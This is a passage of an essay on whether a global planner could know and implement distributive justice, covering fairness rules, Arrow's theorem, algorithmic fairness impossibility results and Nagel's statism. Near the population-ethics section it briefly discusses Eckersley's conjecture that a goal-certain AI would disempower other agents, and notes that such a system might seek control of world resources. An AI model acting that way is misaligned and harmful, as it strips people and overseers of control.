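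Later results depend heavily on whether people agree about the cases. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023) tested 28 models on nearly 1,400 scenarios. Most models made the right choice when it was obvious, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. In ambiguous scenarios, most expressed uncertainty, though some had clear preferences. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) is closer to distributive justice because it tested how models divide goods among people. The models' allocations matched human preferences poorly, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some did much better when they could choose from a list of allocations instead of producing their own. Designing a fair allocation seems to take a different skill from choosing one, and a world planner would need to be able to design one.

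A model that matches its annotators' labels has learned how those people use the word "just". This is evidence against the claim that nobody can apply the word without a definition, but it does not show that the annotators are right. If a company in 1750 had hired slave owners to label examples, a model that matched them perfectly would have learned to label slavery as just. A model can also score well because of which cases researchers choose. Researchers who want reliable labels tend to leave out the examples that divide their annotators, which are the ones where conceptions of justice conflict.

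Learning justice from examples is also harder at a global scale, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A model trained on a thousand cases in which the person who worked hardest was also the person most in need would learn to give the right answers without learning whether work or need had mattered. The difference would appear only in a case where someone needy had done no work. The examples in these collections come mostly from homes, workplaces and shelters, where many considerations support the same answer. For a tax on every country's carbon emissions, those considerations would support different answers, and no annotator has agreed cases at that scale from which a model could learn.

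## What happens when justice is defined exactly?

Economists and philosophers have proposed many exact definitions of a fair distribution, some simple enough to work out on paper. These definitions count against the claim that nobody can specify what justice would be. But they conflict, and according to several theorems, some attractive requirements of fairness cannot all hold at once.

### Three policies and five rules

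A government must choose between three policies for a society of three equal-sized groups. The table gives each group's well-being under each policy. Suppose for now that everyone accepts these figures and the scale behind them.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 25 | 37 |
| B | 6 | 11 | 17 | 34 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

The utilitarian rule ranks policies by the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃, where each *w* is one group's well-being. A has the largest sum, so it ranks first. A prioritarian rule also adds, but it first transforms each figure so that gains to the worse off count for more. If the transformation is a square root, the score is √*w*₁ + √*w*₂ + √*w*₃. A rise from 3 to 4 adds 0.27, while a rise from 24 to 25 adds 0.10. B now ranks first with 9.89, against 9.73 for A and 7.94 for C.

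The leximin rule lists each policy's figures from lowest to highest, compares the lists place by place, and selects the policy with the higher figure at the first difference. C wins because its lowest figure is 7, against 6 for B and 3 for A. Strict equality selects the policy with the smallest gap between its highest and lowest figures. This is also C, with a gap of 0, against 11 for B and 22 for A. Under the sufficiency rule with a threshold of 6, B and C tie for first place because they leave nobody below it. With a threshold of 8, A and B tie for first place because each leaves one group below it, while C leaves all three.

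Each rule has awkward results. A utilitarian would choose A over a policy that gave everyone 12, because A's total is higher than 36. Leximin ranks C above B, although under C group 1 gains only one point while group 2 loses four and group 3 loses ten. Strict equality ranks C above a policy of (7, 8, 20), which would help two groups and hurt nobody. The sufficiency rule with a threshold of 8 ranks A and B equally, although the group below the threshold has 3 under A and 6 under B.

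The prioritarian rule is a family of rules, because a planner could raise each figure to some other power, and the result depends on the power chosen. A wins with a power above roughly 0.63, and B wins with the square root (a power of 0.5). C overtakes B only with a function as steep as −1/*w*⁸. Choosing the power is much the same decision as choosing the weight on earners' income in the tax formula.

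Premise 3 of the definability objection is therefore false if taken literally, because these rules are specific enough for us to tell success from failure. A defender of the objection can still claim that nobody can show which rule captures justice, and the example gives that claim some support. The rules give different answers even though the table contains a perfect forecast. Nozick would reject all five because the table leaves out how each group acquired what it has.

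### Dividing 200 among three widows

A problem that involves only money avoids the difficulty of measuring well-being. The Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and commentary, describes one such problem. A man dies leaving three widows whose marriage contracts promise them 100, 200 and 300, but his estate is worth only 200. Four rules divide the estate as follows, in round numbers.

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
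|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Under the proportional rule, each widow receives the same fraction of her claim, here a third. Equal awards gives each widow min(*c*, *λ*), where *c* is her claim and *λ* is set so that the awards add up to the estate. Equal losses gives each widow max(0, *c* − *μ*), so she loses the same amount *μ* as the others, or her whole claim if that is smaller. The estate is 400 short, and an equal loss of 133 each would exceed the smallest claim, so that widow gets nothing and the other two lose 150 each.

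The Talmud's award puzzled commentators for centuries, because the same passage divides an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to the claims. In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a single rule behind all three awards. It comes from another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

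The widows' awards follow this rule for every pair. Those who claim 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 of that, so she concedes 25 to the second, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which leaves them with 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any estate only one division follows the rule for every pair. When the estate is less than half the total claims, as here, each widow gets half her claim, up to a cap of *λ*, which is 75 in this case.

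Each of the other rules also rests on an axiom, or general requirement. Under the proportional rule, nobody gains by splitting or merging claims. Under equal awards, the widow who is owed 300 could split her claim among three daughters, at 100 each. The five claimants would then get 40 each, and her family would collect 120 instead of 67. Equal awards protects small claims by paying the smallest claimant in full whenever the estate could give everyone as much as she is owed. She would therefore get her whole 100 from an estate of 300. Equal losses protects large claims, and a widow gets nothing if the amounts by which other claims exceed hers add up to more than the estate. This happens to the smallest claimant when the estate is 200.

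The same arithmetic applies to taxes. Suppose three people earn 100, 200 and 300, and the government must raise 400. The proportional rule is a flat tax, the equal awards rule leaves everyone with the same income after tax, and the equal losses rule is a poll tax that takes the same sum from everybody who can pay it.

People who disagree about the shares may find it easier to argue about the axioms. Someone who dislikes the proportional result might still be troubled that the alternative rewards families for splitting their claims. However, all these rules take the claims as given. The widows' claims came from contracts, but nobody has a contract for a share of the world's wealth. In Sen's story of the flute, the children were disputing what creates a claim.

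### Arrow's theorem

The well-being table rests on the assumption that a 7 means the same for every group. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish how one person's well-being compares with another's, and many economists agreed. Without such comparisons, a planner knows only how each group ranks the policies. From best to worst, group 1's ranking in the table is C, B, A; group 2's is B, A, C; and group 3's is A, B, C.

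The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn individual rankings into a ranking for society. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he proposed conditions that a reasonable method should meet. In their usual modern form, they are:

1. The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
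3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no method meets all four.

Majority voting works for the original table, where B beats both A and C by two groups to one. But suppose policy B left group 3 with 5 instead of 17, so that group 3 preferred C to B. B still beats A and A still beats C, but C now beats B. The majority ranking is circular, which violates the first condition.

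Another method, the Borda count, gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second. In the original table, B beats A by 4 points to 3. After the change, all three policies tie on 3 points. No group has changed how it ranks A against B, but B no longer beats A, so the Borda count violates the third condition.

Interpersonal comparisons remove the circle, so the utilitarian rule and leximin each give a complete and consistent ranking. With the changed version of B, the totals are 37 for A, 22 for B and 21 for C, so the utilitarian rule ranks them A, B, C. The lowest figures are 3 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so leximin ranks them C, B, A.

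Sen explored this way out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He showed that exact measurements of each person's well-being are not enough if nobody can compare one person's with another's. Leximin also requires comparing how well off people are, while the utilitarian rule requires comparing only how much they gain or lose. For example, if we add 10 to all of group 1's figures in the original table, every total rises by 10, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but leximin's choice changes from C to B.

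In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that a planner who can compare only gains and losses must use the utilitarian rule, given a few other conditions, such as treating people alike whatever their names. A planner who can compare only levels must use leximin if the conditions also include a slight preference for the worse off.

Inexact comparisons can still be useful. In Sen's example, few people doubt that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than the emperor Nero gained, even though nobody can measure either amount. Suppose that each group's gains and losses in the original table might count for anything from half to twice their stated size. The utilitarian rule still ranks A and B above C, because each does better than C even under the weights least favourable to it. The rule cannot rank A against B, so the ordering is partial. If better research narrowed the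 possible error to a factor of 1.25, the rule would rank A above B.

Arrow's theorem does not prove that justice is undefinable. It applies to methods that use only people's rankings, and anyone who drops one of its conditions can still choose among exact methods. It also concerns people's preferences, whereas a libertarian who gives Carla the flute because she made it is not combining anyone's preferences. Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, accepts that the theorem is sound but denies that it conflicts with ordinary ideas of a fair election.

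But extra information does not remove every conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) notes that theories of fair allocation escape Arrow's result by using more information than he allowed, then proves new impossibility results for principles that put people's benefits on a common scale in different ways.

### When fair predictions conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the software company Northpointe argued publicly about whether COMPAS, Northpointe's risk tool for American judges, was fair. Each side had an exact definition of fairness. ProPublica found that the tool rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

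Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. She used four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. They are linked by the equation

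false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group X reoffends and only a fifth of group Y does.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
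| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Equal precision and equal miss rates force the tool to treat innocent members of group X more harshly, even though nobody programmed it to do so. If a high-risk rating adds two years to a one-year sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.4 years in group X and 1.1 in group Y. Chouldechova found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in her Florida data reoffended. A tool with the example's precision and miss rate would have a false positive rate of about 21% for the Black defendants and 13% for the white defendants.

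In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a simple rating. They required calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. They also required the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders.

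Their result has a short proof. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* that of non-reoffenders. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in each group. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* in each group. If the groups have different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means every prediction is certain and correct. So the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to software.

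People on both sides of the COMPAS dispute shared a concept of fairness but had different conceptions of it. Both sides could appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that this principle could mean that people who behave alike should get the same ratings, or that people with the same rating should be equally likely to reoffend.

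### Are all these measures requirements of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the conflicting measures are not requirements of fairness. He imagined people who are randomly assigned to one of two rooms and each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to do better.

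In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. If the coins land as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. An algorithm that predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 0.5 has a false positive rate of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and it misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden lists 11 statistical measures of fairness, and this apparently fair algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups.

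If Hedden is right, the impossibility theorems are less threatening, because fairness never required all the conditions. His argument is strong against anyone who treats equal error rates as part of the definition of fairness. He concedes that unequal rates may still be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration may not be enough to make an algorithm fair.

Some critics doubt that the coin example applies to people. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different standards of fairness. Hedden concedes that his rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how the coins land, whereas race can affect how people live and what data a court has about them. Other philosophers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, include social context in their standards. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a model is unfair if it is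 less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. The use of a prediction matters too, since extra false positives harm a group if a high-risk rating leads to prison but not if it leads to helpful services.

Lily Hu questions even calibration. A score can mean the same thing for men and women, or for two racial groups, but unless it is perfectly accurate, it cannot mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to. In Hedden's example, the people whose coins will land heads are also a group, and for them a score of 0.6 is much too low. Hedden's defenders could reply that fairness concerns only some groups, but they would then need to explain which ones. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker requirement than calibration, called Spanning, which can be met along with equal error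 rates.

Allowing small departures from exact equality can also make the conflict much milder. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and both groups have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. The false positive rates are then 20% and 13%. If the precision is instead 82.5% in the first group and 77.5% in the second, the false positive rates become 17% and 15.5%. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) tested models on five real datasets and found many that met several supposedly incompatible standards within small margins. This is consistent with another theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, that the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But a court may reasonably tolerate a difference of two points and not one of fifteen.

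More accurate predictions help too. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves that, for scores calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread between outcomes. In the example with groups X and Y, 71% of reoffenders and 38% of non-reoffenders belong to group X, so the multiplier is 0.33. Halving the squared error halves the total. Violations in opposite directions can cancel out, so individual violations can be large even when the total is small.

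A perfect forecaster could satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions, so they conflict partly because the planner lacks knowledge. This is an exception to the pattern in premise 4. The forecaster would still rate different shares of the two groups as high-risk, but Hedden notes that most writers do not think fairness requires equal shares.

A government can also change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who respond to the consequences of a rating, such as the size of a fine. The designer first makes the error rates equal, then adjusts the consequences until both groups behave alike, which makes equal precision possible too. But the same rating may then carry a heavier fine in one group than in the other. Income-scaled fines already work somewhat like this, though many people would object if the scale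 depended on race.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) goes further and concludes that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify an algorithm as fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity across two groups. Two groups can match on every average in the list and still differ in some other way that a further criterion would detect. Satisfying more well-chosen criteria limits how large the remaining difference can be. The proof correctly shows that checklists are limited, but it treats any remaining difference between groups as possible unfairness. Groups can differ without anyone being wronged, as in Hedden's example, where the two rooms have different mixes of coins.

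### Policies that change who exists

All the examples so far have a fixed set of people, but policies on health, education and climate also affect how many people will be born. The simplest rules then give disturbing results. If the goal is the largest total well-being, a world of two trillion people at a level of 1, with lives barely worth living, is better than a world of ten billion people at a level of 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it, but can make adding a tortured person better than adding many happy people. Starting from 1,000 people at 100, adding one tortured person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 1,000 happy people at 90 lowers it to 95.

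The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the trouble is not limited to these two rules. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates one of his theorems, which shows that no complete ranking of populations can meet four conditions. They can be put roughly as follows:

1. Some population of very happy, equally well-off people is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living.
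2. Making existing people better off and adding others whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
3. For any happy group, there is some larger group of badly off people such that giving everyone in both groups the same modest level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
4. If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher well-being is better.

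If the very happy population is 1,000 people at 100, then by condition 2 it would be no worse to raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1. If a million is enough for condition 3, it would be at least as good to have all 1,001,000 people at 2, and by condition 4 better still to have them at 3. So the huge population at 3 is better than the original thousand. But a life at 3 is barely worth living, so condition 1 implies that the original thousand are at least as good, which makes the ranking contradictory.

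Someone who thinks of justice as giving people their due might reply that people who never exist are owed nothing. The theorem would then be about which outcomes are better, not which are just. This reply is partly persuasive, but it gives a planner no guidance on policies that change population size.

Eckersley, a computer scientist, thought the results mattered for AI systems and rigid bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He was less worried about Arrow's theorem, because its limits on comparing people's welfare may not apply to AI systems. Learning a goal from human feedback would not avoid Arrhenius's theorems, which apply to any complete ranking, however a system acquires it. Mixing total and average welfare does not help much either. A mixture that seems sensible for today's population might give the average almost no influence if new technology allowed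 a far larger population.

A planner could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in defending the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree deeply about it. He proposed that the system use a partial ordering or attach an explicit level of uncertainty to each comparison.

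He also proved how much uncertainty this takes. In the example, the planner must leave at least two comparisons open. If it declined only to compare the original thousand with the huge population at 3, the other three steps would still imply that the huge population is better. If the planner uses probabilities instead, at least one of the four steps must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong. For a circle with *n* steps, the minimum is 1/*n*.

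Eckersley admits that such a planner may have no clear way to act when it cannot rank its options. It could ask for human supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing. None of these is ideal. For example, a government that does nothing about population still affects how many people are born.

Eckersley also conjectured that uncertain goals would make powerful AI systems safer. He expected a system completely certain of an open-ended goal to disempower other agents in almost all cases, because they might get in its way. If its goals were uncertain, he expected it to leave other agents alone unless they threatened a wide range of objectives. He did not prove either conjecture, and the second is doubtful. A system unsure whether to maximise total or average well-being could still seek control over the world's resources, because that control would be useful for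 either goal.

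## Can one policy be just to everyone on Earth?

A world tax would cover more than eight billion people with no common parliament, whereas Denmark's tax laws cover about six million people, who elect the parliament that writes them. Some philosophers think that people without a shared government cannot owe each other distributive justice, so a world policy could not deliver it. A separate worry, which goes back to Plato, is that no general rule can be just to many people who all differ.

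### Nagel's argument that justice needs a state

Rawls objected to inequalities that come from accidents of birth, such as having rich parents. Being born in a rich country is just as much an accident, so his objection seems to apply to the whole world. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel agreed that both are accidents but rejected this conclusion.

Nagel asked why inequality needs any justification once nobody is destitute. The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005), a libertarian review of the article, notes that a libertarian could agree with him up to this point. He answered that citizens are both subject to their state's laws and partly responsible for them. A state forces a cleaner to respect property and pay taxes, and it claims to do so in her name. If the state's laws leave a banker with fifty times her income, she can ask why she should accept them.

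A weaver in a poorer country may suffer more from the same state's laws, for instance if it charges a heavy duty on her cloth. But the state does not charge the duty in her name or ask her to uphold it. According to a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), the state needs to show her only that its policies respect her basic human rights. The notes question why responsibility for a rule should make arbitrary inequalities objectionable. Nagel needs that connection, because someone could share responsibility for a law and still think that large differences in income are fair.

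Nagel accepted that people have duties to prevent starvation, assault and murder anywhere in the world. Lowry (2008) explains in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* that these humanitarian duties have a threshold, whereas duties between citizens depend on how much each has compared with the others. If $3 a day were enough to meet basic needs, the humanitarian duty would end once everyone had $3 a day. The gap between someone on $3 and someone on $300 would be an injustice only if they shared a state.

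Nagel's objection differs from the definability objection because he thought that justice had a meaning but that the conditions for it did not exist between countries. Similarly, the offside rule has a meaning but does not apply to people who are not playing football. The humanitarian duties he accepted also give a planner a fairly definite goal, close to the sufficiency rule, though he would refuse to call it distributive justice.

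### Rawls and the limits of assistance

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also confined egalitarian justice to single societies, but he thought other principles of justice apply between them. He imagined representatives of "peoples", meaning organised political communities, choosing these principles behind a veil of ignorance that hides how large, rich or powerful their own people is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* lists the eight principles he thought they would choose. These include requirements that peoples keep treaties, honour human rights, fight only in self-defence, stay out of each other's affairs, and help peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

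The list does not include Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities within a society only if they benefit its worst-off group. That principle applies as long as the society exists, while the duty of assistance ends when every people can govern itself decently. Assistance might involve little money, since a country can have valuable resources but terrible institutions. Rawls expected advice and help with institutions to matter more than money.

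Rawls gave the example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because each had freely chosen its own path. But a child born in the pastoral country did not choose that path. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan similarly objects that Rawls extended the same respect to some undemocratic peoples, whose members may be poor because of decisions they had no part in.

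Rawls also relied on the factual claim that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. If trade rules or past conquest matter more than he thought, it is harder to hold a country responsible for its own poverty. Better evidence could therefore change how his theory applies, even if the definition of justice stayed the same.

### Trade, borders and force

Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that Rawls's principles apply to everyone. Rawls said that justice governs the terms of social cooperation, and Beitz pointed out that people across the world already cooperate through trade and investment. He concluded that the veil of ignorance should also hide which country people belong to. In 1989 Thomas Pogge described nationality as "one further deep contingency", like race or social class. He thought that global institutions were unjust if a feasible alternative would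 do better for the worst off.

The British philosopher Brian Barry doubted that trade creates such a strong relationship. He observed that the spice trade did not unite East and West in a single cooperative enterprise. He was probably right about spices, but modern traders depend much more on shared rules. *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, by Christian Barry and Laura Valentini, mentions rules on trade and money, and states' recognised rights to control their borders and sell their natural resources. These rules affect what people everywhere can earn, including people who never trade abroad.

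Nagel could reply that shared rules are not enough, because justice requires an authority that uses force in people's names. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel challenged him in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006). Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members must accept its rules as a package, and a country that left would lose access to markets it cannot do without. Cohen and Sabel therefore think it almost facetious to tell citizens to complain only to their own government for having joined. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts that justice requires political authority but argues that the WTO has the right kind. According to Harry's post *Nagel's Atlas* (2005) on the blog Crooked Timber, A. J. Julius also started from Nagel's assumptions and reached a global conclusion.

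Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points to a more direct use of force. States stop foreigners at their borders every day, and this affects their lives so deeply that some risk death to get across. Nagel had answered that a state does not impose its immigration laws in the name of the people it keeps out. Abizadeh calls this answer perverse because it would let a ruler escape the demands of justice by dropping any pretence of acting for his subjects.

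Colonial rule tests Nagel's view. He held that it falls under justice because colonial rulers expected their subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests. His defenders could add that even brutal governments usually claim that people have a duty to obey them. But Abizadeh replies that Nagel's condition must still exclude some purer kind of force, or it would exclude nothing. Under that condition, the closer a tyrant came to simply enslaving people, the less anyone could criticise him as unjust. This is a serious problem for Nagel, since it is hard to believe that people who use force owe their victims less when they make themselves less accountable.

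Critics of Nagel need not conclude that everyone on Earth has a claim to equal shares. Cohen and Sabel allow for duties that go beyond humanitarian aid but fall short of equality, and Valentini (2009) also draws on the idea of coercion to develop a position between the statist and cosmopolitan views. A planner could then owe the weaver fairer trade rules but not a salary equal to a banker's.

### Can people have duties before the institutions exist?

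Abizadeh distinguishes between what has to exist before demands of justice arise and what people need to satisfy those demands. A football match, for example, needs players before anyone can play fairly or unfairly. It also needs a referee to help keep the play fair. If players start kicking each other and there is no referee, the kicking is still unfair, and that is a reason to find one.

Abizadeh thinks institutions are a means of achieving justice. Rawls focused on them partly because many fair exchanges can, over time, leave some people with far worse opportunities, and only institutions can correct this. If people already trade across the world, the same reasoning supports creating global institutions, and their absence would mean only that justice is incomplete. Abizadeh adds that even if a just world government were impossible, people could still use other means to make global arrangements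 less unjust.

Samuel Freeman, a defender of Rawls, objected that a global difference principle would have nobody to carry it out and no legal system to apply to. He also thought it unworkable for every country to calculate how each of its decisions affects the poorest people in the world. Barry and Valentini reply that nobody would have to make these calculations. Governments could agree to change the rules on trade, migration or the sale of natural resources, and then see whether the poorest people did better. Freeman's argument shows that some methods would fail, but to rule out the principle as unworkable, he would need to show that no government or group of governments could make any progress.

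According to Lowry, a poor country may accept bad terms because a rich one could do it serious harm, even if the rich country never makes a threat. Lowry argues that a rich country that wants to continue such dealings has a duty to help create a common authority that could make the terms fair. Mraz (2010) argues more broadly that Nagel's own reasons for leaving anarchy and forming a state are also reasons for forming a global authority. The Mises Review objects that Nagel gives people no reason to form even a national community of the kind he describes. All three critics point out that Nagel says too little about whether people ought to share a state, although he explains what they owe each other once they do.

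A world policy with real authority would largely remove Nagel's obstacle. Suppose an assembly taxed everyone on Earth, enforced the tax and claimed to act for all of them. On Nagel's account, the weaver and the banker could then demand distributive justice from it, because both would be subject to an authority that acted in their names. A voluntary treaty between governments would not have this effect, but it would have much less power to change people's shares.

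Nagel expected global authority to come first and justice later. In a passage that Lowry quotes, Nagel wrote that global justice would most likely begin with "patently unjust and illegitimate global structures of power" that suited the strongest states, and that people could then try to make more democratic. But the designers of a world tax authority can foresee that its subjects will have claims of justice from the day it opens, so they have a reason to plan for those claims.

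Dissent's *Achieving Global and Local Justice* raises another difficulty, which is that a global despot might enforce the one true account of justice, but it is hard to see how the despot's rule could itself be just. That is a reason to care who imposes a policy, even if everybody knows exactly what justice requires.

### One rule for people who differ

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea argues that law can never prescribe exactly what is best and most just for everyone, because people and their actions differ too much and human affairs keep changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when something better turns up. He also compares lawmakers to a trainer with a large class, who has to set roughly the same diet and exercise for everybody. Individual instructions would be better, but no ruler can sit beside every citizen all day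 to give them.

The visitor allows that someone could know what is best. A doctor who leaves written instructions before a journey should change them if he comes home early and finds that the patient needs something else. In the same way, a ruler who truly understood ruling should be free to overrule the law. But such rulers are extremely rare, and citizens doubt that anyone could hold so much power without abusing it, so the visitor recommends strict obedience to the law as the second-best arrangement.

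Plato's argument counts against premise 4, the claim that no gain in knowledge or computing power would help. His ruler lacks the time and attention to guide each person separately. A planner that could follow eight billion lives might write different instructions for each person, provided it also had the ruler's knowledge of what is best. Plato assumed that such knowledge is possible, but supporters of the definability objection deny that it is.

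Aristotle gave a different explanation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Legislators have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general rule is right in every case. A sensible legislator picks the rule that is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle attributed these errors to the variety of human actions, not to the law or the legislator. He thought a judge faced with an exception should decide as the legislator would have done if present, and he called this correction equity. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding people with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the law as written, although the legislator was obviously thinking of weapons.

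Even rare exceptions to a worldwide rule affect a huge number of people. A rule that gives the right result for 99.9% of eight billion people gives the wrong result for eight million.

Aristotle gives the definability objection more support than Plato does, since on his view even an excellent legislator could not write a rule that covered every case. But to practise equity, judges must sometimes be able to see what is just in a particular case when the rule gets it wrong. Aristotle therefore supports premise 3 only if specifying justice means writing a complete code. People can also assess success and failure by judging particular cases, as a court does when it acquits the man with the ring. A world policy could allow such judgement through local courts, appeals and exemptions.

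The goal of a policy can also be more general than its instructions. A planner who follows the leximin rule can give a diabetic and an athlete different rations while pursuing a single goal.

### A one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a policy gives each of eight billion people a benefit worth one extra day of healthy life, but also a one-in-a-million risk of death. About 8,000 people would die, losing 40 years of life each, and nobody can predict who. Assume that a day of life has the same value for everyone, although cultures may not share a measure of that value.

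A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses. Eight billion days is about 22 million years of life, while the deaths take away 320,000 years, so the policy is clearly worth it. For each person, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 21 minutes, much less than the day gained.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this way of adding up different people's gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it can't be justified by principles that no one could reasonably reject. On this view, called contractualism, each person's objection is considered separately. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thought Jones should be rescued at once, however many millions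 are watching, because no single viewer would lose as much from the interruption as Jones would from waiting.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects (ex ante) or by how they end up (ex post). On the ex ante view, everyone in the example accepts an expected loss of 21 minutes in return for a gain of one day, so nobody has a good objection and the policy is acceptable. On the ex post view, the policy is wrong because 8,000 people will each lose 40 years, while without it nobody would lose more than a day. Those who die therefore have the strongest objection.

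These two views differ more as the policy covers more people. When it is uncertain whether anyone will die, one way to apply the ex post view is to multiply a victim's loss by the chance that there will be a victim.

| People covered | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 15 days |
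| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 25 years |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | almost 100% | 40 years |

The benefit to each person is always one day, so the strongest objection outweighs it once the policy covers 69 people. A contractualist who used this method would allow the policy on an island of 60 people but not in a village of 100, even though each person faces the same odds in both. Population size does not change the other two verdicts. For a utilitarian, total gains and losses grow in proportion, and for an ex ante contractualist, each person's prospects stay the same.

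*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view with a case about a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each child with a paralysed limb. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A doctor treating a single child could reasonably choose the riskier vaccine for that child's sake. Frick argues that vaccinating a million children with the riskier vaccine repeats the same gamble, and that each gamble is justifiable to the child who takes it. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later moved towards the ex ante view.

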